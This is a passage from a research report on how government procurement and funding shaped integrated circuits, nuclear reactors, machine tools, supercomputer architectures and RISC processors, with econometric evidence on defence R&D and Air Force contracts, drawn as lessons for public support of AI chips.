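| 1966 | 53% | $148 million | $78 million | $70 million |
| 1967 | 43% | $228 million | $98 million | $130 million |
| 1968 | 37% | $312 million | $115 million | $197 million |

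The government's purchases grew every year, and its share fell only because other buyers' purchases grew faster. Prices fell at the same time. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) projected that the average price would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970, and one simple Fairchild circuit already cost 99 cents when the article appeared.

Experience in production explains part of this fall. Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* cites Tilton's estimate that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time a company's cumulative output doubled. At that rate, if a company that had made 10,000 circuits filled an order for 200,000, the size of Apollo's, its cumulative output would double more than four times and its unit cost would fall to between 21% and 38% of the starting level. If it had already made 10 million,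 the same order would reduce its unit cost by about 1% or less.

A new AI chip would benefit less from this effect if its manufacturer already had most of the relevant experience from making other companies' chips. An optical or in-memory chip that needs a new manufacturing process would be more like the integrated circuit of 1962.

### How military orders reached civilian buyers

Some military circuits went straight into civilian products, but more often suppliers used their experience with military orders to design separate commercial circuits. When Fairchild cut its prices in May 1964, spokesmen for two rivals told the trade magazine Electronics (1964) that the company was dumping circuits that had failed to meet government specifications. If they were right, strict military standards had created a supply of cheap parts for customers with looser requirements.

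The way the government bought mattered as well as the amount. Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to invest its own money in a product that met military needs. In 1959, new companies received 22% of federal research contracts in semiconductors but accounted for 63% of the industry's sales. The US military was willing to buy from new companies, whereas Western European defence ministries mostly used established suppliers. It also required that a second company be able to make each circuit, so suppliers had to share designs and production knowledge.

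Civilian demand would probably have developed without Minuteman and Apollo, though later. Fairchild was investing its own money, and computer makers wanted smaller and more reliable electronics. The government had also made it easier for new companies to enter through a 1956 antitrust settlement, under which the telephone company AT&T licensed its semiconductor patents to all comers at nominal rates. But IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, had decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 computers. Without military orders, suppliers would have had to persuade such customers while their circuits were still expensive and unproven.

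The armed forces had much less success when they tried to lead the industry again. Their share of American semiconductor purchases, including separate transistors, fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977. In 1979 the Defense Department started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme because commercial companies had become reluctant to make chips for it. The programme met its first performance goals, but by 1988 its cost was approaching $1 billion and only one aircraft was receiving upgrades that used the chips. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, citing security rules that might restrict commercial sales. Other companies developed similar chips with their own money.

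Slomovic notes that this programme resembled the earlier ones in several ways, including its use of multiple approaches and its focus on military needs. The market had changed, however. In 1962, a government could be the entire market for integrated circuits by spending $4 million. Public programmes for AI chips face a market more like that of 1979 than 1962.

### The light-water reactor

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms with neutrons. Most designs use a moderator to slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split further atoms, and a coolant to carry away the heat. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both, which makes it compact. But ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel must be enriched, meaning it contains a higher share of the easily split form of uranium than natural uranium does. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier kind of hydrogen,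 absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium.

The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, where space is scarce. It also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf*, but later replaced it with a light-water one. A power station has plenty of room, so the Navy's reasons did not automatically apply there. But the Navy had a working design and an experienced team when the government wanted a civilian plant.

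Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how the team under Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's reactors, adapted a reactor design for the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* to build the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The plant was running less than four years after construction began. Milton Shaw, who led the work, became head of the government's reactor development division in 1964, and companies extended the Navy's design for commercial use. The Navy's choice of reactor thus carried over into civilian power through experienced people and companies as well as the design itself.

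Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used this history to illustrate the theory of increasing returns that Arthur modeled. Cowan argued that the Navy's early adoption and heavy development of light water gave it a lead that other designs could not overcome, even though light water was "considered inferior" to some of them. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market, and their only surviving competitor was CANDU, Canada's heavy-water design.

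The rival designs did have technical advantages. Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter, and the more advanced ones turn about 40% of their heat into electricity, compared with about a third for light-water reactors. Operators can refuel a CANDU reactor without shutting it down. These advantages don't necessarily make the electricity cheaper, because construction usually accounts for most of the cost. Gas-cooled reactors are larger for the same power, and CANDU reactors use heavy water, which is expensive.

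Gas-cooled reactors also had a fair chance of dominating the market. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that they seemed poised to do so in the first years of civilian nuclear power, although it accepts Cowan's view that factors outside the technology largely drove the choice of reactor. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes a history by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, according to which Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-graphite reactors the basis of the world's nuclear programmes. The last sale was to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered the design.

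Their failure fits two explanations. Light water may already have been too far ahead for two medium-sized countries to catch up, as Cowan's argument implies, or the gas-graphite reactor may have been worse value. Deciding between them would require knowing what a gas-cooled or heavy-water reactor would have cost after as much investment and construction as light water received, and nobody built enough of them to find out.

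Private companies reinforced the Navy's choice. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants to power companies at fixed prices and lost money on them, partly to establish a market. Liebowitz and Margolis expect selling at a loss to help a better technology catch up, but here the owners of the leading technology did it. They had a reason to spend the money because they were ahead.

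If the Navy had chosen another design, civilian reactors might have looked different, at least in the United States. That makes the reactor a stronger example of government influence over a technology's direction than the integrated circuit, where the government mainly sped up a design that companies had already invented. The reactor is also a warning, because power companies inherited a design that officials had chosen mainly for a ship.

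### Numerically controlled machine tools

Machine tools cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists traditionally guided the cutting, but a numerically controlled machine follows a sequence of coded numbers, originally stored on punched tape. The US Air Force funded the first major development of numerical control from 1949 because new aircraft needed large parts with complex curves. The work began at the Parsons Corporation, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter blades, and moved to MIT, where engineers demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

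Few manufacturers wanted to buy such expensive machines. The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984), describes how the Air Force created a market by paying for more than a hundred in aircraft companies' factories. It also supported a programming language called APT, which could describe very complex shapes but required a large computer and specially trained programmers. The government covered these costs for big aircraft companies, but small workshops could not afford them.

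Noble contrasts numerical control with record-playback. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated to make later parts. General Electric and others had built such systems by the late 1940s. Noble argues that managers and military officials preferred numerical control partly because it moved decisions from machinists to engineers and programmers in an office. In his account, the Air Force's requirements and the managers' wish for control favoured a complex technology over one that might have suited ordinary workshops better.

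Later events in Japan support part of this account. During the 1970s, Japanese manufacturers developed simpler and cheaper numerically controlled machines, many of them for small and medium-sized companies, and by the early 1980s they had taken a large share of the American market. *Learning and path-dependence in the diffusion of innovations* (Mazzoleni, 1997) compares how the technology spread in different countries and links the differences to what manufacturers and users learned early on. American producers had learned to serve aerospace customers who cared more about performance than price, and that experience was less useful when a much larger group of customers wanted an affordable machine.

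Japan is a helpful comparison because it offers an actual alternative path, which the reactor case lacks. But its path was not independent of the American one, since Japanese companies could learn from two decades of American work. They also built many of their machines after microprocessors had made electronic controls much cheaper, and Japan's government supported its machine-tool industry. Weaker military influence was therefore only one of several differences between the countries.

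Critics have also questioned Noble's explanation of why record-playback lost to numerical control. Record-playback could repeat only what a machinist was able to cut, and some aircraft parts had curves that were extremely hard to produce by hand. A recorded sequence was also difficult to change, whereas a programmer could correct the numbers. Japan's success further weakens this part of Noble's argument, because the cheaper Japanese machines used numerical control rather than record-playback. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that Air Force money pushed American producers towards complex and expensive versions of numerical control, but probably did not prevent a better method from replacing it.

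A similar problem could arise if public laboratories set the requirements for an AI chip. A supplier might learn to satisfy a few expert users with large support teams, then find that ordinary companies want something cheaper and easier to program.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Case histories are good for tracing how a decision happened. Dates show that Kilby built his circuit before the Air Force hired Westinghouse, and records from the missile programme show that a contractor proposed the new technology. A researcher relying on a statistical comparison could easily miss both facts and attribute an effect of purchasing to research grants.

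Historians wrote about these three technologies because they became important, which makes government influence look more reliable than it is. Between 1950 and 1963, the armed forces also funded Tinkertoy, Micro-Module, two thin-film programmes and molecular electronics. None became the industry's main way of building circuits. A list of famous products would include the integrated circuit, with its large military orders, but leave out these five programmes.

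The cases also come from one country during the Cold War, when the armed forces could pay high prices and were often the main customer. They are not enough to establish how often public orders change an industry, or whether the same methods work when private buyers spend far more. A fairer sample would include every programme of a given kind, even the failures, as a history of government-funded supercomputers can partly do. Researchers would also need to compare the funded industries or places with similar ones that received less public money, as statistical work on the space programme does.

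## Government-funded computer architectures from the 1960s to the 1990s

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its day, usually built for scientific calculation. For decades, governments, especially the US government, funded new supercomputer designs and bought many of the finished machines. This is a close precedent for public spending on AI chips. Several programmes tried to replace the industry's usual architecture, two of them partly to advance AI.

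### The weapons laboratories as customers

Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, were among the most demanding computer buyers. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined their influence in a 1991 study, later reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. The study draws on technical histories, laboratory reports, and interviews with about twenty current and former staff. Because the weapons programs were secret, its account of what they needed rests largely on what staff could tell an outsider.

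MacKenzie separates mainstream supercomputers from more radical ones. Mainstream designs started from a computer that carried out one instruction at a time, and engineers gradually found ways to overlap the work. Pipelining starts an instruction before the previous one has finished, and vector processing applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers. Programmers could still write a program for these machines as a single sequence of steps. Radical designs divided one problem among hundreds or thousands of processors, so programmers had to reorganise their programs.

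The leading mainstream designer was Seymour Cray, first at Control Data and later at Cray Research. Livermore helped bring Cray's Control Data 6600 to market in the early 1960s by buying one when the company was running short of money, about a year and a half before the machine was even partly working. The 6600 became the first supercomputer to succeed both technically and commercially. Livermore did less well with LARC, a computer it had helped to specify. LARC cost $19 million to develop, against a bid of $2.85 million, and was only about twice as fast as a computer IBM already sold.

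MacKenzie concludes that the laboratories had a large influence on what people meant by a supercomputer. Their simulations needed fast floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers in the same calculation. Weather forecasters wanted this too but had less money, while business customers cared little about it and code-breakers mainly wanted to manipulate large volumes of data. Livermore also popularised measuring speed in megaflops, or millions of floating-point operations a second, and testing computers with a set of short programs called the Livermore Loops. Manufacturers that tuned their computers to do well on the Loops were responding to Livermore even when they sold to other customers.

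The laboratories had much less influence on specific architectures. Livermore persuaded Control Data to change how the 6600 handled zeros, and its staff believed their needs led Cray Research to add instructions for collecting scattered data. But in the 1980s Los Alamos could not get Cray Research to add hardware for finding errors in programs. By then the laboratories were a small part of the market. Nuclear laboratories in three countries had bought four of the eight Stretch computers IBM sold in the early 1960s, but Los Alamos and Livermore bought only about ten of the nearly 150 Cray X-MPs installed by the late 1980s.

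Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory makes larger claims in its own history, listing early time-sharing systems and compiler improvements among its contributions to commercial products. Most of these contributions are software, so they do not contradict MacKenzie's finding about architecture.

Los Alamos's greatest effect on computer architecture may have been unintended. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann spent two weeks there working with punched-card machines that could do several calculations in parallel, and the wiring frustrated him so much that it put him off parallel computing. Seidel, in *From Mars to Minerva*, also traces his later preference for serial processing to this work. Most computers for the next generation followed the sequential design associated with von Neumann, though the unreliable and expensive parts of the 1940s were another good reason to choose it.

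### Why weapons programs favoured the mainstream

Weapons designers relied on two main kinds of calculation. One was the mesh calculation, in which the program divides space into cells and works out how quantities such as pressure and temperature change in each cell over a series of short time steps. The amount of computation grew quickly, according to MacKenzie's figures.

| | Early 1960s program | Late 1980s program |
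|---|---|---|
| Cells | 2,500 (50 × 50) | 125,000 (50 × 50 × 50) |
| Quantities stored per cell | 15 | At least 200 |
| Operations per cell in each step | 200 | 20,000 |
| Numbers held in memory | 37,500 | At least 25 million |
| Operations in each step | 500,000 | 2.5 billion |

Every cell in a mesh goes through much the same calculation, so a mesh suits a radical machine in which many processors carry out the same instruction on different data.

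The other method, Monte Carlo simulation, follows the random histories of particles such as neutrons. At each step the program draws a random number to decide whether a neutron scatters, is absorbed by an atom or splits one, and each outcome leads to different instructions. These choices are called branches, and they can make up 30% of the instructions in a Monte Carlo program. A branch can force a pipelined processor to discard work already started. When several processors must all carry out the same instruction, a branch makes some wait while others follow a different path. IBM intended Stretch to run Monte Carlo programs 240 times as fast as an earlier model, but it achieved less than a tenth of that speedup.

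Livermore nevertheless came close to choosing a radical machine. In 1964 Daniel Slotnick, an engineer at Westinghouse, offered to build it a computer called SOLOMON, with 1,024 simple processors working in step. The laboratory's computer specialists liked the idea, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled the money, would not fund development and agreed only to lease the finished machine. Westinghouse declined because it would have had to pay for a risky design that it might never lease to anyone else. Control Data won the competition with the STAR-100, the first vector supercomputer any company proposed. Pull funding favoured the less radical design here because only a company with a safer proposal would accept the terms.

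The STAR-100 also shows how a specification can go wrong. Livermore staff told MacKenzie that the computer "met our specifications, but not our expectations." Control Data's designers could not see the secret weapons programs, so Livermore gave them a declassified sample to use as the contract's speed test. The finished computer ran the sample seven times as fast as Control Data's previous model, exceeding the fivefold speedup the contract required. But the sample had no branches that depended on the data. Of several hundred weapons programs at Livermore, only twelve ran successfully on the STAR-100.

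The laboratories had checked the approximations in their programs against real nuclear explosions. They could in principle have rewritten the programs for a new architecture, but a radically different program would have needed new tests. The United States carried out about 40 tests a year in the 1960s and never more than 20 a year after 1971. Reliance on the tested programs was an unusually strong form of lock-in, and it made the laboratories slow to adopt the highly parallel machines of the 1980s. MacKenzie suggests that Livermore's choice in the 1960s may have been decisive in keeping Slotnick's kind of design out of mainstream supercomputing.

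### ILLIAC IV

Slotnick took the idea to the University of Illinois, where it became ILLIAC IV. The money came from what is now the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research for the American military. The plan in 1966 was for 256 processors, in four groups of 64, to carry out a billion operations a second.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that the cost rose from $8 million to $31 million by 1972, when the builders finished only one of the four groups. Software eventually doubled the total. The machine became fully operational only in 1975 and ran at about 50 million operations a second, a twentieth of the target. Counting only hardware, each unit of speed cost almost 80 times as much as planned.

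Much of the trouble came from trying several new technologies at once. Texas Instruments fell a year behind on the processor chips, so the builders switched to chips with seven logic gates instead of twenty. The replacements took up more room, which forced a change of memory. Signals between processors then arrived late, and engineers had to halve the clock speed.

ILLIAC IV eventually worked, and from 1975 until its operators retired it in 1981, it was the fastest computer in the world for some problems, such as fluid flow. It was also the first computer with all its main memory in semiconductor chips. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office in the early 1980s, therefore regarded it as a successful demonstration, but Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's next big architecture programme, thought it was an example of what not to do. Squires has the better case on value for money, since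 DARPA could have tested new memory chips without building the rest of the machine. No company sold a commercial version of ILLIAC IV.

### Strategic Computing and the Connection Machine

In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing programme, which spent more than $1 billion over ten years. It was partly a response to Japanese plans for AI computers. DARPA wanted a driverless land vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. Kahn estimated that intelligent software would need a thousand times more computing power to run in real time, and expected most of the gain to come from parallel machines.

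Squires tried to avoid the mistakes of ILLIAC IV. Each project was to introduce as few untested technologies as possible, ideally one, so that engineers could trace any fault. DARPA would fund several architectures at different stages of development and drop those that made too little progress. Universities that wanted to build a full prototype usually needed an industrial partner, and the teams also had to write software. By mid-1986 the architecture programme had 23 projects. DARPA allocated the programme about $85 million for 1985 to 1987.

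The best known was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis had begun to design as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The full version had 65,536 very simple processors, each with its own small memory. An ordinary computer sent out one instruction at a time, and all the processors carried it out together on their own data. To smooth an image of 256 by 256 pixels, for example, each processor could handle one pixel and average the brightness of its neighbours at the same time as all the others, whereas a conventional computer would work through the pixels in turn. Hillis mainly wanted to use the machine to search networks of linked facts, which many AI researchers then considered the route to machine intelligence.

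In early 1984 DARPA approved $3 million for a version with a quarter of the processors, with an option for another $1.65 million to build the full machine. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, used the award to help raise another $16 million from private investors. It finished the first prototype six weeks early and began selling the full machine in 1986. This is good evidence that public money can bring an unusual design to market at low cost.

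Adoption is harder to judge because DARPA was also a customer. It bought about half of Thinking Machines' first dozen computers and gave researchers access to them. By 1994 the company had sold 150 computers across three models, at least 24 of them to DARPA. Many of the other buyers were universities and public laboratories that relied on federal money, so the remaining sales are also weak evidence of private demand.

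The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, reviewed DARPA's parallel computing work in 1993. Its report, *High Performance Computing*, noted that most of the machines DARPA had placed with researchers came from Thinking Machines and Intel. It recommended a wider range of computers, public information on their performance, and more support for software. This criticism suggests that DARPA had moved away from Squires's original plan to test many designs and choose between them based on the results.

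In June 1993 a Connection Machine at Los Alamos topped the first TOP500 list, a ranking of the world's fastest computers. Its maker, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. Defence budgets had fallen after the Cold War, and larger companies such as IBM, Intel and Cray were selling their own parallel computers.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which helped prompt Strategic Computing, took a narrower approach to AI. From 1982 to 1992, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) on computers for logic programming, in which the user gives the computer facts and rules instead of a list of steps. For example, given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent and the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, the computer can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent.

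A large problem might involve millions of these inferences, and a computer can often try several rules at once. The project therefore designed parallel inference machines and a programming language to divide the work among their processors. It originally aimed for between 100 million and a billion inferences a second. Japanese manufacturers built five models, the largest with 512 processors.

The machines worked, but hardly anyone outside the project used them. Ordinary workstations were improving quickly and could run logic programs too. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, and a follow-up project adapted the programming language to run on standard computers. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a report on American supercomputing, concludes that the project posed little threat to American companies, but that fear of it greatly increased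 American spending.

The Fifth Generation project and the Connection Machine both began with the view that intelligence consists of manipulating facts and symbols, but AI later moved towards neural networks. Officials who wanted to support AI had to guess which methods would matter in ten years, and logic programming was a reasonable but wrong guess. The Connection Machine was general enough to find other uses, including fluid dynamics and document search, while the Fifth Generation project's inference machines had fewer.

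### How ordinary microprocessors caught up

A microprocessor puts a whole processor on one chip. For years supercomputer designers avoided the cheap transistors in these chips because they were slow. But sales of personal computers and workstations paid for continual improvement, and by about 1990 Intel was advertising a chip whose speed approached that of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976. In 1989 Eugene Brooks of Livermore gave a talk, "Attack of the Killer Micros", about this threat to conventional supercomputers.

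A small company that designed its own processors was now competing with microprocessors whose improvements were funded by millions of customers. If ordinary microprocessors become 50% faster each year, a custom processor that takes four years to develop must be about five times as fast as the microprocessors on sale when development begins just to match those on sale when it is finished.

The National Research Council lists more than 40 failed ventures in high-performance computing, many of them inspired by Strategic Computing. The list includes Pixar, which sold image-processing computers before it succeeded in films. Conventional suppliers also struggled. Control Data closed its supercomputer subsidiary in 1989, and Seymour Cray's second-to-last company went bankrupt in the 1990s. Mass-produced chips were outcompeting almost every processor that sold in small numbers, so the failure of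 the radical machines does not prove that parallel computing was a mistake.

DARPA adapted fairly quickly, putting more of its money into parallel computers with commercial processors from the late 1980s. Thinking Machines also gave up its simple custom processors, and its last model, the CM-5, used SPARC chips, a type Sun Microsystems had developed for workstations.

### What outlasted the machines

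Critics called DARPA's programme a failure that harmed the market. The National Research Council replied that engineers learned how to connect large numbers of processors and that bigger companies hired many of these engineers when the start-ups closed. IBM, Sun, Silicon Graphics and others then sold parallel computers successfully. By 2003 American suppliers had 98% of the market for high-performance technical computers.

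The market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because an American trade case had kept Japanese supercomputers out of the United States for much of that period. The movement of trained people is more convincing evidence, although the National Research Council gives no count of them and knew of no objective assessment of Strategic Computing as a whole. The council also acknowledges that several programming languages from the period fell out of use and that most users still found the tools for parallel machines inadequate.

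Some technical ideas lasted longer. ILLIAC IV researchers developed much of the early technology for vectorising compilers, which rearrange ordinary programs to use vector instructions. Programmers of the later parallel machines wrote software in which each processor keeps its own data and sends messages to the others. *The U.S. Government Role in HPC* (Neely, 2014) describes how a community group made this approach a common standard in 1994. Argonne, a public laboratory, wrote a free version that ran on almost any computer, so users could change suppliers without rewriting their programs from scratch.

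Carnegie Mellon University's Warp, another Strategic Computing project, was closer to today's AI chips. It was a systolic array, in which processors pass data directly to their neighbours. The arithmetic units in Google's TPU would do the same more than two decades later. H. T. Kung, who led the project, had helped invent systolic arrays in the late 1970s. General Electric built a commercial version of Warp, and Intel helped fit each processor and its supporting parts onto one chip. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau used Warp to train a neural network that steered a vehicle.

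The DARPA programme's most likely effect was to give the industry methods and experience it would need sooner than it would otherwise have had them. The programme had little success in getting companies to adopt the particular architectures it funded. DARPA did not invent the systolic array, and Google might well have used one without Warp. Parallel computing would probably have developed without the programme too, because cheap microprocessors gave dozens of private and university groups the same reason to try it.

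### MOSIS and RISC processors

DARPA had a more lasting influence on processors through its VLSI programme, which did not favour one architecture and aimed to make chip design accessible to more people. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, which means putting many thousands of transistors on a chip. In the late 1970s few universities could have their own chips made, because manufacturing required a set of masks, the patterned plates that define each layer of a chip, and these cost the same for ten chips as for ten thousand.

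Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox simplified the rules of chip design by expressing dimensions as multiples of one basic length. Designers could then keep using the same layout as manufacturing improved and that length shrank. In 1981 DARPA began to fund MOSIS, a service that put designs from many groups on the same wafer. If a production run cost $60,000 and 40 groups shared it, each would pay $1,500. A designer sent a file over a computer network and got finished chips back, usually within a few months.

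Roland and Shiman call MOSIS "invisible infrastructure". The Connection Machine depended on it, since Hillis's group used the service in 1981 to make an early chip for sending messages between processors. A failed chip cost little, and DARPA did not have to decide in advance which designs were best.

The most important results were reduced instruction set computer (RISC) processors. Many processors at the time had large sets of complicated instructions, some of which programs rarely used. A RISC processor has a smaller set of simple instructions, which makes it easier to pipeline and frees space on the chip for other uses. IBM developed the approach in the 1970s with its own money but was slow to sell it. DARPA then funded groups under David Patterson at Berkeley and John Hennessy at Stanford, which used the new design methods to build working RISC chips with small teams of students. Sun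 based SPARC on the Berkeley work, and Hennessy helped found MIPS to sell processors based on the Stanford work.

Given IBM's work, RISC would probably have reached the market anyway. But the university chips gave smaller companies a design they could use, and engineers who understood it, when the workstation market was growing quickly. Public funding could have more influence there than in the supercomputer market, where a new processor had few possible buyers. DARPA also helped create the competition that ended some of its own projects. Thinking Machines, for example, replaced its custom processors with SPARC, which descended from another DARPA programme.

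MOSIS had a limited ability to change the industry. It paid for prototypes, but companies still had to find the much larger sums needed for a commercial processor and its software. It also used standard manufacturing processes, so it could do little for a design that needed a new one.

### ASCI's turn to commodity parts

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and the laboratories then needed far more computing power because simulation had to replace testing. MacKenzie had speculated that the end of the Cold War might instead free them to explore new architectures. In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to provide the computing power they needed.

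ASCI bought parallel machines that industry could build largely from parts it already sold. The first, ASCI Red, eventually had more than 9,000 Intel Pentium Pro processors, a type also used in ordinary workstations and servers. In late 1996 it became the first computer to pass a trillion operations a second on the TOP500's standard test. The Next Platform, a high-performance computing publication, links the rapid growth in the laboratories' capacity under ASCI to clusters (groups of computers joined by a fast network), which were much cheaper to expand than traditional supercomputers.

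The laboratories now had to rewrite their programs for parallel machines, something they had avoided for thirty years. They mostly influenced how suppliers connected the processors and made thousands of them work together. S&TR (2003), Livermore's research magazine, describes how the laboratory worked with Compaq and the network company Quadrics on a cluster called TeraCluster2000. It credits this work with enabling Compaq's successful bid for ASCI Q, a much larger computer at Los Alamos.

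In 2000, Compaq won the roughly $200 million contract for the ASCI Q supercomputer with its Alpha processor, one of the fastest available. In June 2001, before ASCI Q was finished, Compaq announced that it would phase out Alpha and move to Intel processors. Alpha had too few other customers to survive, even with one of the largest supercomputer orders in the world.

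## Statistical studies of public purchasing and private innovation

Economists try to estimate what companies would have done without public money by comparing companies, industries or places that received a lot of funding with similar ones that received less. The main difficulty is that officials choose whom to fund. A simple comparison exaggerates the effect of the money if they pick companies that were going to succeed anyway, and understates it if they support companies in trouble. Most of the studies below therefore look for funding that varied for reasons unrelated to the recipients' prospects.

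### Defence budgets and company research

Public money for research and development (R&D) can crowd out private spending if companies use it for work they would have paid for themselves, or crowd in private spending if it makes further research more worthwhile. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tested which effect is larger, using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French companies.

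One method uses changes in defence research spending, which rises and falls with wars and politics. Suppose a government adds €100 million to its defence research budget after a security crisis, and aerospace normally receives 30% of that budget. Researchers would predict a €30 million increase for aerospace and measure how much private research follows. The prediction excludes any extra money that officials gave the industry because they expected a breakthrough there.

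On average, a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, so a government that funds chip research may help foreign competitors too. *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) reports €0.85 of extra company research for each public euro across 12,539 French companies. This is good evidence that public money can increase the total amount of research. But a chip company may put its extra research spending into any architecture, including the one it already sells.

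A larger defence budget may also lead companies to expect more orders later. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, studied this possibility in the United States, where a company that performs well on a government research contract often gets the production contract without competition. They call this guaranteed demand. It resembles an advance market commitment, except that the government makes no binding promise.

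One study of 4,520 publicly traded companies between 1980 and 2015 predicted each company's research contracts from government funding for the rest of its industry and, in some tests, from the gap between what agencies asked Congress for and what they received. An extra $10 million in research contracts led companies to spend about $5.3 million more of their own money on R&D. The companies also published more scientific papers and employed more prominent scientists, but they did not obtain more patents.

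The size of this effect is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly $1 million to $9 million based on the standard error. Without the correction for officials' choices, the estimate is only about $0.4 million. Belenzon and Cioaca argue that the raw data hide the effect because agencies tend to support companies in difficulty. That is plausible, but most of the estimated effect then depends on the correction.

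They also looked at the end of the Cold War, when the government moved research contracts from some industries to others. Companies that gained from the change published more and hired more scientists, but their total research spending did not rise. These companies may have changed the kind of research they did by moving money from product development to science.

The evidence for the effect of guaranteed demand itself is indirect because research contracts do not record a promise of later purchases. Of the companies that won a research contract, 81% later received a production contract without competition, compared with 35% of companies that won no research contract. The effect on company research was concentrated in large companies that could also manufacture the product, and it weakened as the government separated research from production contracts. *The Private Value of Innovating for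 the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that the value of research contracts to companies is linked to later production contracts only when large or vertically integrated companies receive those production contracts without competition.

A government that wants new kinds of chip but orders without competition commits itself to one design before it has seen how the others perform in use.

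### War research and the space race

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the American research effort in the Second World War, including work on radar. The paper uses data on all the inventions the office funded to trace later developments in the places and technologies that received the most support. The funding helped create local clusters of high-technology companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

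Gross and Sampat also found that wartime research permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies the office had funded. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that public money can change the direction of technology. But the shift they found is between fields, so an increase in radar patents after the war would count as a change of direction whichever type of radar inventors chose. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from the war.

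The space programme had more limited economic effects. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied manufacturing industries in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. NASA hired companies that were already good at space technology, so Kantor and Whalley needed a measure of ability that did not depend on NASA's choices. They took a list of useful technologies from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in each county had already worked on them. They compared how these industries and others grew before and after the space race began.

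Kantor and Whalley said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that employment, output and capital grew by 35% to 50% in the industries favoured by the moon programme. They found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and little evidence that companies became more productive. Each dollar of spending raised output by about $0.30. Kantor's explanation is that the programme mostly combined and sped up existing ideas.

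Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft put the increase at $1.60 per dollar, more than five times the published figure, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to how they calculate it. They also note in the draft that the method misses spending at universities and NASA's own centres, and any benefits outside manufacturing. For chips, a more important limitation is that a comparison between counties cannot detect a benefit that reaches all of them equally, such as the lower price of integrated circuits that Apollo's orders helped bring about for every buyer in the country.

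### Narrow and open competitions at the US Air Force

A government that wants an alternative AI chip must either specify the architecture or let companies propose one. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest statistical evidence on this choice, examining small research contracts at the US Air Force.

The contracts are part of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Traditionally, officials set narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, and companies competed to work on them. In 2018 the Air Force added open topics, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. The two kinds of competition ran at the same time and used the same review process. Winners of narrow topics received about $150,000 for nine months of work, while winners of open topics received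 about $50,000 for three months, mainly to study whether their technology would be useful to the Air Force. Both could then apply for a larger award to build a prototype.

Winners and losers differ in many ways, so Howell and colleagues concentrated on companies close to the cutoff for an award. Evaluators independently score each proposal's technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force adds up the scores, ranks the proposals and funds them from the top until the topic's money runs out. An average narrow topic attracted about 14 proposals and funded two or three. If three win, the companies ranked third and fourth may be almost equally good, and a slightly different score from one evaluator could have reversed their places. A difference between one such pair is weak evidence, but a consistent difference across hundreds of topics is probably an effect of the award.

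This method, called regression discontinuity, fails if officials can move companies they favour above the line. Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of companies just above it, and companies on either side had similar ages, sizes and records. The results were similar when they used only the two companies nearest the line on each side.

The main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The table shows the effect of winning on their outcomes by January 2023, in percentage points. The open-topic column sums two of the study's estimates.

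| Later outcome | Share of all applicants | Effect of winning a narrow topic | Effect of winning an open topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
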